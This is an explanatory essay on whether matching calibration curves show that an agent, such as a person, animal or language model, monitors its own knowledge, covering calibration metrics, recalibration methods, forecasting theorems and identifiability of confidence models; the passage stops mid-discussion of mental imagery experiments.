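# Calibrated Confidence and Metacognition: What Matching Confidence Curves Do and Do Not Show

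## What are calibration and metacognition, and what would link them?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident an agent says it is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days for which she gave a 60% chance of rain. Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes, as when a student skips an exam question because she notices that she can't think of the answer. Psychologists have long studied the two together because a person's confidence reports are the most convenient evidence of what she knows about her own knowledge. A confidence report is any response that expresses how likely an answer is to be right, such as a number, a word like "probably", a wager or a refusal to answer. Monkeys, dolphins, rats and large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can all give some of these reports.

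Data of this kind invite an argument that runs as follows.

1. System A monitors its own knowledge.
2. System B has the same confidence curve as A: at each level of stated confidence, the two are right equally often.
3. So B monitors its own knowledge, or does so in the same way as A.

A is usually a person, and B may be an animal or a language model. The conclusion contains two claims. The first is that B has metacognition, and the second is that B shares A's process, meaning the steps and information A uses to arrive at its confidence reports. The second claim is stronger. If A's process is a form of self-monitoring and B shares it, then B monitors itself too, but B could also monitor itself through a different process.

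Neither claim follows from the two premises alone. Concluding that "B monitors itself" also requires the premise that only a self-monitoring system would produce such a curve, and concluding that "B does it as A does" requires the premise that only A's process would. A more modest argument treats the match as evidence rather than proof, and requires only that a self-monitoring system be more likely than any other to produce the curve. Even that depends on what information a curve contains, which is easiest to see by building one.

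### From a table of answers to a curve

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gives each answer a confidence of 50%, 70% or 90%. An examiner marks the answers and counts how many are correct at each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The calibration curve plots the last column against the first. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. This agent's curve is on the diagonal at 50% and ten points below it at 70% and 90%, so the agent is overconfident at those two levels.

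If confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, few answers share exactly the same number. Researchers then sort the answers into bins, for example one for every ten percentage points, and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal that the bins approximate as

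$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert c_b - f_b \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $c_b$ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and $f_b$ is the bin's average confidence. For the table above, the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08.

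The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ in each answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the agent in the table scores 0.2100. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard way of splitting this score into three parts. It is the variance of the outcomes (0.2176), plus the squared calibration gaps (0.0080), minus the resolution (0.0156). The variance is largest when half the answers are right, and the resolution is the extent to which the share of right answers differs from one confidence level to the next. Two agents can therefore reach the same Brier score with different mixtures of these parts, for instance because one had easier questions and the other used the confidence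 scale better.

The last measure concerns sensitivity, that is, how well confidence separates an agent's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f_{\text{right}} > f_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f_{\text{right}} = f_{\text{wrong}})$$

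The agent in the table has 68 right and 32 wrong answers, which make 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,060 pairs and ties in 716. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,060 + 358) / 2,176, or about 0.65. A value of 0.5 means no sensitivity. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence reports, so if the agent halved every number, its AUROC would stay the same but its calibration would get much worse.

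### Calibration without sensitivity, and the reverse

Calibration and sensitivity can come apart completely. Below are three imaginary agents, each of which gets 70 answers out of 100 right.

| Agent | Confidence reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 100% on right answers, 99% on wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

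The flat agent resembles a hypothetical model in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The inflated agent comes from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but is far too high on the wrong ones. Calibration and the ability to separate right from wrong also diverge in real systems, though less sharply. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) plots the confidence of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. The model's AUROC was 0.778, well above chance, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

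A calibration curve also doesn't show how many answers lie behind each point, as Guo and colleagues warn. The graded agent's curve has two points, both on the diagonal. Another agent could state 90% on 90 answers, of which 81 are right, and 50% on 10 more, of which 5 are right. Its curve would be identical, but its AUROC would be 0.65 instead of 0.74. So premise 2 can be true of two systems that differ in how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones, apart from any difference in how they do it.

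Adding AUROC to the comparison helps, but AUROC also changes with the difficulty of the task. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person guessing between two options. Half her answers are right, but only by chance, so no amount of insight could tell her which ones. Psychologists therefore often use a corrected measure based on meta-d′. They work out how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to give the observed confidence reports, then divide this by how good the subject actually was. Servajean and Servajean applied this measure to GPT-5 and two other language models on three tasks, including judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. All three models showed substantial sensitivity but fell short of the ideal ratio of 1 on every task.

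Pooling results across subjects can also mislead. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of confidence reports from 33 language models, includes a model with an overall AUROC of 0.71 that scored 0.89 on applied subjects but 0.49, about chance, on natural science.

### Monitoring, private signals and public cues

Definitions of metacognition usually start from Nelson and Narens (1990), *Metamemory*, which divides cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of words or searching memory for an answer. The meta level contains a model of what the object level is doing, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and it updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta level starts, continues or stops what the object level does.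 A student revising for an exam monitors her learning when she judges that she has not yet learned a definition, and exercises control when she keeps studying it for that reason.

This is the working definition here, although theorists disagree about exactly what metacognition requires. In *Metacognition*, Proust (2025) contrasts those who require an explicit judgement about one's own uncertainty with those who think a feeling of uncertainty is enough.

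The definition of metacognition concerns the flow of information inside a system. A calibration curve includes only the system's outputs and whether they were right, and none of the measures above has a term for where the confidence came from. We should therefore expect metacognition and calibration to diverge, and in people they do. Nelson and Narens describe early experiments in which people who had just studied pairs of numbers and words judged which answers they would later recognise. Their judgements were very consistent, even on retesting, but had almost no predictive value. Nelson and Narens did not conclude that these people lacked metacognition. They eventually attributed the failure to the material, which had not been stored in long-term memory well enough for anyone to monitor it. Poor accuracy therefore does not show that monitoring is absent.

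A distinction from research on animals helps clarify whether confidence can be accurate without monitoring. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) sorts the possible mechanisms behind apparently metacognitive behaviour into four classes and compares two everyday questions. In the first, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, and you try to recall it before answering. In the second, a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. If you are a psychologist, you will say yes, probably correctly, without searching your memory, because you don't yet know what the question is. You base your answer on your training, your record with such questions and what six-year-olds tend to ask.

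With the book title, you rely on a private signal, which is information about your own cognitive state that an outside observer does not have. With the child, you rely on public cues, which are information about difficulty that an observer could use equally well. Hampton points out that your friend could judge your chances with the six-year-old about as accurately as you can. Your friend would do much worse with the Skinner title. A cue is public if people can use it without access to your present state of mind, so public cues may include facts about you, such as your profession or your past results.

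The distinction is also a problem for premise 1. The same psychologist could be well calibrated on both kinds of question, with similar curves, even though she consulted her memory for only one kind. So even if people can monitor themselves, they may not have done so on the questions that produced a given curve. This is a real possibility for language models too. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's success about as well as its own, which is roughly what one would expect if the estimate relied on public cues.

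### Why the measure passes for the thing

The inference from calibrated confidence to metacognition is attractive mainly because researchers measure metacognition in people by how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. Fleming and Lau reason that healthy people who can monitor themselves are more often right when they are confident, so the strength of that association can serve as a measure of metacognition. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 such measures, including AUROC and meta-d′. He calls them valid on their face because they assess how closely confidence matches reality. He also tested them by altering a small share of the trials in existing data, lowering confidence by one point where the answer was right and raising it by one point where it was wrong. All 17 measures fell, which is good evidence that they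 register the link between confidence and accuracy. The test does not show what produces that link, and by Rahnev's own count 15 of the 17 do not come from any model of how people arrive at their confidence.

In human research this does little harm, because researchers already have many other grounds for believing that participants have metacognition, and they use an AUROC to measure how good it is. Even so, Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, not as descriptions of the underlying process. With an animal or a language model, researchers have to infer that the ability exists from a good score, without the background knowledge that made the score meaningful in people.

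Current writing on language models is inconsistent about this distinction. Steyvers and Peters define metacognition as the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance, and treat calibration and sensitivity as its two key facets in both people and models. They write that a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to its answers, can "suggest the presence of metacognition", much as a rat's willingness to wait longer for a reward suggests confidence in its choice. They also cite work in which people and language models were both overconfident on the same task and had similar sensitivity, which is close to premise 2. But they do not draw the conclusion, and they warn that models can seem to engage in metacognition as people do when they may not be. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey that Steyvers co-wrote, describe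 the alignment of confidence with performance as a well-established indicator of metacognition, but also report that the field has no agreed definition of metacognition for language models.

Cacioli avoids the problem by explicitly defining monitoring, for his purposes, as the degree to which some internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones. He doesn't require a distinct second system that does the monitoring. This is a legitimate choice, and it makes half of the inference easy, since any model whose internal signal has an AUROC reliably above 0.5 then monitors itself by definition. But the word no longer means what it meant for Nelson and Narens, who required one level to be informed about another. The definition also doesn't support the claim that B monitors itself in the same way as A.

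## How can an agent be well calibrated without monitoring itself?

The argument from matching curves fails if an agent that does not monitor itself can produce the same curve as one that does. An example shows that this can happen. Four agents take a quiz with 500 questions on familiar topics and 500 on obscure ones. Each gets 450 of the familiar questions right (90%) and 300 of the obscure ones (60%).

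Agent A bases its confidence on how strongly it retrieves the answer from memory. Retrieval is strong on familiar topics and weak on obscure ones, and A says 90% when it is strong and 60% when it is weak. Agent B ignores retrieval strength and uses the topic label above each question, saying 90% for a familiar topic and 60% for an obscure one. Agent C is far too confident, saying 99% on familiar questions and 80% on obscure ones. But an outsider who knows C's past results has made a fixed table that converts 99% to 90% and 80% to 60%, and the examiner sees only the converted numbers. Agent D, like the flat agent described earlier, always gives its overall success rate, which is 75% here.

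| Agent | Source of the confidence report | Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strength of its own retrieval | 90% or 60% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| B | Topic label | 90% or 60% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| C | Outsider's table | 90% or 60% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| D | Overall success rate | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

On a familiar question, A's squared error is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, which averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. On an obscure question, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The Brier score is the mean of the two, 0.165. There are 187,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 90,000 of them, and the two tie in 82,500. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (90,000 + 41,250) / 187,500 = 0.70.

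B and C give every question the same number as A, so they have the same curve and the same scores. If the three also miss the same questions, their results are identical on every question. No statistic computed from confidence reports and outcomes could then distinguish them, including AUROC and other measures of sensitivity. (Statisticians would say that the process is not identifiable from these data.) Yet A, unlike B, monitors itself in Nelson and Narens's sense, because information about its memory search reaches its confidence report.

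The example assumes that A's retrieval is equally strong on every familiar question. In a real memory, retrieval strength would vary, and A would probably be more confident on the familiar questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. B could not match this pattern with its present label, but it could with a finer label that also marked the harder familiar questions. A more reliable way to make A's and B's confidence differ is to disrupt A's retrieval without changing the topics.

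### What the Brier score adds up

D is as well calibrated as the others, but its score is worse. The three-part split of the Brier score that Fleming and Lau describe shows why. It is usually called Murphy's decomposition and first appeared in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Take all the answers to which an agent gives the same confidence $f_b$, and let $c_b$ be the share of them that are right. Their mean squared error is

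$$(f_b - c_b)^2 + c_b(1 - c_b).$$

The first part is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the agent had stated exactly the right share. Averaging over all confidence levels, and writing $\bar{c}$ for the overall share of right answers, gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(f_b - c_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - \bar{c})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{c}(1-\bar{c})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

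Despite its name, the reliability term is better when it is low, and it is 0 for all four agents. The uncertainty term is the variance of the outcomes, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which is also the same for all four, so they differ only in resolution. A, B and C sort the answers into one group with 90% right and another with 60%, each 15 points from the average, so their resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225 and their Brier score is 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165. D puts all the answers into one group and has no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.1875. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* likewise describes the uncertainty term as the score of a judge who always states the base rate, and notes that the decomposition, unlike the score itself, needs binned forecasts.

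C's raw reports of 99% and 80% give a Brier score of 0.189, slightly worse than D's, even though C separates easy questions from hard ones and D does not. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability is the score of the original forecasts minus the score after recalibration, here 0.189 − 0.165 = 0.024. Resolution is the score of the base-rate forecast minus the score after recalibration, here 0.1875 − 0.165 = 0.0225. The resolution came from C's sorting of the questions, and the outsider's recalibration removed the miscalibration. Neither term depends on what process C used to sort the questions.

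### Correcting confidence from outside

C has many counterparts among machine-learning systems. Engineers often train a classifier, find that its confidence is too high, and correct the numbers without changing the classifier. Guo and colleagues compared several such methods for neural networks. The simplest is histogram binning:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the system.
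2. Sort the system's answers into bins by their raw confidence.
3. Work out the share of right answers in each bin.
4. From then on, replace any raw confidence that falls into a bin with that bin's share.

Applying this to C produces the outsider's table. Of the 500 answers given with 99% confidence, 450 are right, so 99% becomes 90%. In the same way, 80% becomes 60%.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead of a table. It takes the system's raw score $s$ and returns

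$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers that make the known outcomes most probable. For C, let $s$ be the logarithm of the raw odds. A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so $s$ is 4.60, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so $s$ is 1.39. The best fit is $a$ ≈ 0.56 and $b$ ≈ −0.37, which again turns 99% into 90% and 80% into 60%.

Both methods need an answer key but no information about how the system arrived at its score. As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling also keeps the confidence reports in the same order, so C's AUROC is 0.70 before and after. It can't create resolution where there was none. An agent that said 99% to everything would, after scaling, say 75% to everything, as agent D does. The correction also doesn't respond to changes in the agent. If C forgot much of what it knew about the familiar topics but still said 99%, the table would still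 return 90%.

For a recalibrated system, a curve on the diagonal is mostly evidence that someone fitted the correction well and tested it on questions similar to those used for fitting. Anyone comparing a system's curve with a person's needs to know whether the confidence scores come from the system alone or include such a correction.

### Calibration on any sequence whatever

The outsider has C's raw reports to work with, but calibration is possible with even less information. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) considers a forecaster who must state a probability of rain every day and knows only her past forecasts and the past weather. It proves that if she may choose her forecasts partly at random, she can follow a rule that will almost surely make her calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. The same result applies if the event is "my answer was right" instead of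 rain, so an agent that learns after each question whether it was right could give calibrated confidence reports without reading the questions or consulting its memory for the answers.

The randomness is essential. If the forecaster's rule is deterministic, a rainmaker who knows the rule and controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance. He can then make it rain on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, so that every forecast is at least 50 points off. V'yugin (2008) presents the argument in this form in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, crediting it to Oakes and noting that Dawid gave a different proof in the same year, 1985.

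In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) answered a question Dawid had raised about Bayesian forecasters, who derive all their forecasts from one initial probability distribution, the prior. Dawid had shown that such a forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some prior would make her calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes showed that no prior does. If the real chance of rain each day is a fixed function of her forecast that never equals the forecast, then on the days when she says 30%, the share of rainy days settles at a value other than 30%. The same is true of every other number she uses.

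A forecaster who randomises escapes this trap because the rainmaker has to settle the weather before he knows her forecast. He may know that she will say either 40% or 60%, and the odds of each, but not which she will pick. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that this is enough. Suppose first that she knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. She then knows the probability of rain each day and can announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. She says 70% only when the probability is between 65% and 75%, so over many such days the law of large numbers keeps the share of rainy days between about 60% and 80%. For each strategy the rainmaker might use, she therefore has a reply that keeps her calibration error to ten points.

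The forecaster now needs a single strategy that works against every rainmaker. Having a good reply to each rainmaker does not normally guarantee that such a strategy exists. But von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 does guarantee it in a two-player game where both players have finitely many options and may choose among them at random. Rounding the forecasts and fixing the number of days makes the options finite. So one randomised strategy keeps the expected error to ten points against any rainmaker, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the rainmaker's plans. Hart recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

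Hart shows that a forecaster choosing among $N$ evenly spaced forecasts can guarantee an expected ECE of at most $1/N$ after $N^3$ days. With ten forecasts from 5% to 95%, the expected error is at most ten percentage points after 1,000 days, the length of the quiz above. Reducing that limit to five points would take 8,000 days. The minimax proof shows only that a strategy exists, but others have constructed explicit ones. V'yugin describes one by Kakade and Foster that needs very little randomness because it computes each forecast deterministically and randomizes only the rounding.

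In their later review *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) conclude that calibration cannot distinguish a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities. They report that checking calibration separately on many subsets of days, such as those after two dry days, also fails if the list of checks is countable, because a randomised forecaster can pass them all. Sandroni extended the result to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and very probably passes a forecaster who knows the truth. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably, but she may need a great deal of computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that runs quickly but that she could pass only if she could factor large numbers, which nobody expects to be able to do efficiently.

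The theorem guarantees calibration but not resolution, so an ignorant forecaster may do no better than agent D. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend testing experts by their Brier score, which also reflects how well they sort the days into groups with different chances of rain. This score would distinguish A from D, but not A from B, because A and B sort their questions identically. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proposed a criterion so strict that any two series of forecasts that meet it must agree in the long run, given the same information. That criterion can't distinguish A from B either, because it concerns only the forecast numbers, which are the same for both.

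Foster and Vohra's forecaster is a poor model of people in most confidence experiments, because she depends on learning the outcome every time. Their theorem still shows that calibration by itself requires no knowledge of the questions or of one's own mind. Agent B's method is much closer to how people may arrive at their confidence.

### Confidence as knowledge about the world

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked how someone decides whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. In their theory, she first tries to settle the matter from memory. If she recalls that Heidelberg has fewer than 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000, she answers "Bonn" and is 100% confident. When this fails, as it usually does with general-knowledge questions, she builds a probabilistic mental model. She thinks of the two cities as members of a reference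 class, such as German cities, and looks for cues that go with size in that class. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German division. Each cue has a validity, which for two cities $a$ and $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ is larger} \mid \text{the cue favours } a \text{ over } b).$$

Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988/89, the football cue had a true validity of 0.91, meaning that when only one of two cities had a team, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. The person tries her cues roughly in order of validity and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. That cue determines both her answer and her confidence. If it is the football cue, she chooses the city with the team and says about 91%. If no cue distinguishes them, she guesses and says 50%.

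Calibration then follows from having learned the environment well. If she has learned the football cue's true validity from experience, and the questions are a fair sample of German cities, about 91% of the answers she bases on that cue will be right.

The theory also predicts when calibration will fail. Quiz writers favor misleading questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but most people choose New York. A cue is right less often on such questions than in the world at large, so a person who relies on it as usual will be overconfident. The same person should show little or no overconfidence on questions drawn at random.

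Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. For the representative set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 pairs. For the selected set, they took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. A second experiment with 97 new students used 21 cities, which make 210 pairs, and told the students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be right.

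| Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Experiment 1, representative | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, selected | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Experiment 2, representative | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

On average, overconfidence almost disappeared on the representative questions, as the theory predicts. But the curve for these questions was flatter than the diagonal, because the students were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, and the two errors cancelled out in the average. When the students said they were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 72.4% on the selected questions.

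The selected questions also differed in subject and were harder. To test whether the subject mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the selected set, and participants were just as overconfident about them. This makes the subject an unlikely cause, but because the two sets were equally hard, comparing them can't separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty. A 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, which Gigerenzer and colleagues reanalysed, provides better evidence on this. Its participants predicted the results of upcoming basketball games, which nobody could have selected for being misleading. They got fewer of these right than of the general-knowledge questions, yet were less overconfident about them.

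The theory also competes with an older account, in which people first choose an answer and then search their memory for reasons to support it. If so, asking them for a reason against their answer should make them less overconfident. When Koriat and colleagues tried this in 1980, overconfidence fell by only one or two points, a change that was not statistically significant. Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as support for their view that a single cue produces both the answer and the confidence in it, but this null result also fits other explanations.

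### Is cue-reading a kind of metacognition?

B and the students predict their own success, often well, so they could be said to have metacognition of a kind. Whether they do depends largely on what their confidence is about. In the theory of probabilistic mental models, a person who says 91% is relying on a fact about cities with and without football teams, not on an assessment of her own abilities. The number is also her chance of being right, because she picks the city that the cue favours.

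Gigerenzer and colleagues contrast this with a judgement that is about oneself. After every 50 questions, the students in the first experiment estimated how many they had got right. According to the theory, this estimate requires a different mental model, in which the reference class is past tests and the cues include one's earlier results. On the selected questions, the students were 14 points overconfident about single answers, but their estimate of the total was only about one answer too low. On the representative questions, they showed almost no overconfidence about single answers but underestimated the total by about nine in 50. When participants in the second experiment were asked afterwards how they had arrived at their confidence, most gave examples of cues, such as that a city was in the Ruhr, where most cities are large. Nothing in the interviews suggested that they had used their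 expected success rate. People's accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence, but the difference between the two judgements also suggests that confidence in single answers did not come from an expected success rate.

Agent B is a harder case if it learned its 90% and 60% from its own past results. It then knows something about itself, and one could reasonably call that metacognition in a broad sense. But anyone with access to B's record could know the same thing, just as Hampton's friend can judge the psychologist's chances with a six-year-old's question. And if B drew a blank on a familiar question and had to guess, it would still say 90%, whereas A would say 60% because its confidence depends on what happens during the search. So even if we call B's self-knowledge metacognition, that doesn't show that B monitors what it knows as it answers.

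The objection is stronger for the people the theory describes. Whether they can answer directly from memory depends on the state of their memory at that moment. One cue Gigerenzer and colleagues list is whether a person has heard of one city but not the other. An observer who knew everything about German cities would still not know which names that person recognises. A person who reasons as the theory describes thus combines private signals with public cues, and her calibration curve does not show how much she relies on each.

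## When do different processes produce the same confidence data?

Researchers could not use the quiz results to distinguish agent A, which consulted its memory, from agent B, which read a topic label, but they could do so with an experiment that disrupted A's memory. Whether researchers can distinguish two processes therefore depends on what they vary and what they record in the experiment.

This is the question of identifiability, which has an exact definition. Suppose two models of how an agent arrives at its confidence each have some adjustable settings, written $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, such as how noisy the agent's memory is. With its settings fixed, each model implies a probability for every record $y$ that the design could produce. A record might contain only an answer and a confidence report, or it might also include the question and the response time. The design cannot distinguish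 the two models if every setting of one has a counterpart in the other such that

$$P_1(y \mid \theta_1) = P_2(y \mid \theta_2) \quad \text{for every possible record } y.$$

If the two models never match in this way, enough data will eventually distinguish them, but the amount needed can be large. Suppose one agent is right 70% of the time at some confidence level and another is right 71% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference reliably takes about 33,000 answers from each agent at that level, and few experiments are large enough to collect that many.

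The match can also hold in only one direction. Model 1 may reproduce everything that model 2 predicts and also allow results that model 2 excludes. Data from a system that works as model 2 describes could then never rule out model 1, but some other data could rule out model 2.

Confidence data can fail to identify the underlying process for three reasons. Researchers may condense the data into a curve, they may not specify how an inner signal becomes a report, or one complete process may produce the same data as another.

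### What a curve leaves out

Two students each answer 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions. The first reports 90% confidence on every history question and 60% on every chemistry question. The second reports 90% when an answer comes to mind within two seconds, which happens on half the questions in each subject, and 60% when it takes longer. Both students get 90 of their 100 answers at 90% confidence right, and 60 of their 100 answers at 60%.

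The two students have identical calibration curves, Brier scores and AUROCs, but a table of confidence by subject shows that the first student's average confidence in history is 90% and the second's is 75%. Two models that imply the same distribution over full records must also imply the same curves, but very different records can produce the same curves.

This failure is the easiest to fix because the experimenter already has the necessary information. She only has to compare the models on individual answers instead of on the curve.

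### Two observers with identical ratings

Even the full record may not be enough to tell the models apart if they don't specify how an inner signal becomes a report. Suppose someone watches dots on a screen, says whether they are drifting up or down, and rates her confidence from 1 to 4. On each trial, her visual system gives her a single noisy measurement, $x$, which is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and mean $+m$ when the dots drift up or $-m$ when they drift down. Both directions are equally likely.

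By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the dots are drifting up are then the probability density of $x$ for upward drift divided by its density for downward drift:

$$\frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x+m)^2/2s^2}} = e^{2mx/s^2}$$

The best policy is to answer "up" when $x$ is positive and "down" when it is negative. Turning the odds into a probability gives the chance that this answer is correct:

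$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2m|x|/s^2}}$$

The chance depends only on $|x|$, the distance of the measurement from zero, and increases with it. For $m = s = 1$, the chance is 0.73 at a distance of 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.95 at 1.5.

Two observers can choose in this way but rate their confidence differently. One calculates the probability of being correct and gives a higher rating as it passes each of the thresholds 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The other knows nothing about probabilities and uses only the distance, with thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

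| Rating | Probability observer | Distance observer | Share of trials | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.73 | below 0.5 | 24% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.5 to 1 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 1 to 1.5 | 21% | 92% |
| 4 | above 0.95 | above 1.5 | 31% | 98% |

Given the same measurement, the two observers always give the same answer and the same rating. An observer who used any other quantity that rises with distance, such as its square, would also match them if she could place her cut-offs freely. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) state the general rule that if two inner variables always rise and fall together, we cannot tell from ratings which of them the observer uses.

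They point out that brain recordings can leave the same ambiguity. Researchers have found activity in monkeys, rats and people that rises and falls with confidence, mostly in tasks where the stimulus varied along a single dimension. In such a task, the activity could represent either the measurement or the probability of being correct.

If observers report percentages instead of ratings, badly calibrated reports would count against the model in which they work out the probability and report it honestly, because that model predicts calibrated reports. But well-calibrated reports can't rule out the possibility that an observer has only the distance. She may have learned from feedback that she is right 88% of the time when the distance is 1, in which case she will also say 88%.

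### Breaking the match

The two observers match only while $s$ stays the same. Suppose the experimenter makes some displays noisier, so that $s$ is 2 instead of 1, and mixes the two kinds of trial at random. On the noisier trials, the probability of being correct at a distance of 1 is 0.62. The probability observer now needs a distance of 4 to reach 0.88 and give a rating of 3, while the distance observer still needs a distance of 1.

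Both observers' accuracy falls from 84% on the clear trials to 69% on the noisy ones. The probability observer gives a rating of 3 or 4 on 52% of the clear trials but 7% of the noisy ones. The distance observer's share of these high ratings rises from 52% to 66%, because noise pushes more measurements far from zero. No single set of distance cut-offs could reproduce the probability observer's drop in high ratings.

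The distance observer could restore the match by moving her cut-offs from trial to trial, but she would then need to know how noisy each trial was as well as the distance. The experimenter also has to prevent her from learning new cut-offs by trial and error. Adler and Ma varied the reliability of tilted patterns at random over six levels and gave no feedback on individual test trials in their main experiment, so that participants couldn't learn which combinations of tilt and reliability led to success. The participants took the noise into account, though not quite as the probability observer would.

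Researchers can simulate competing models to find the conditions that best separate them. Rong and Peters (2023), in *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition*, did this for four models of how people judge which of three stimuli is strongest and how confident they are. All four make the same choices, so only confidence could distinguish them. Rong and Peters simulated 10,000 trials for each of 1,331 combinations of stimulus strengths, picked the three combinations where the models' confidence differed most, and tested students on those. Two models that had seemed equally good in earlier research differed starkly in how well they predicted the students' confidence. Rong and Peters call their results preliminary as to which model is correct.

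### How whole theories can mimic each other

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what mental images are made of. Some held that an image resembles a picture, with its parts laid out in space, and others that it consists of propositions, abstract statements such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle". In one of the disputed experiments, Cooper and Shepard asked people whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. The participants took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads.

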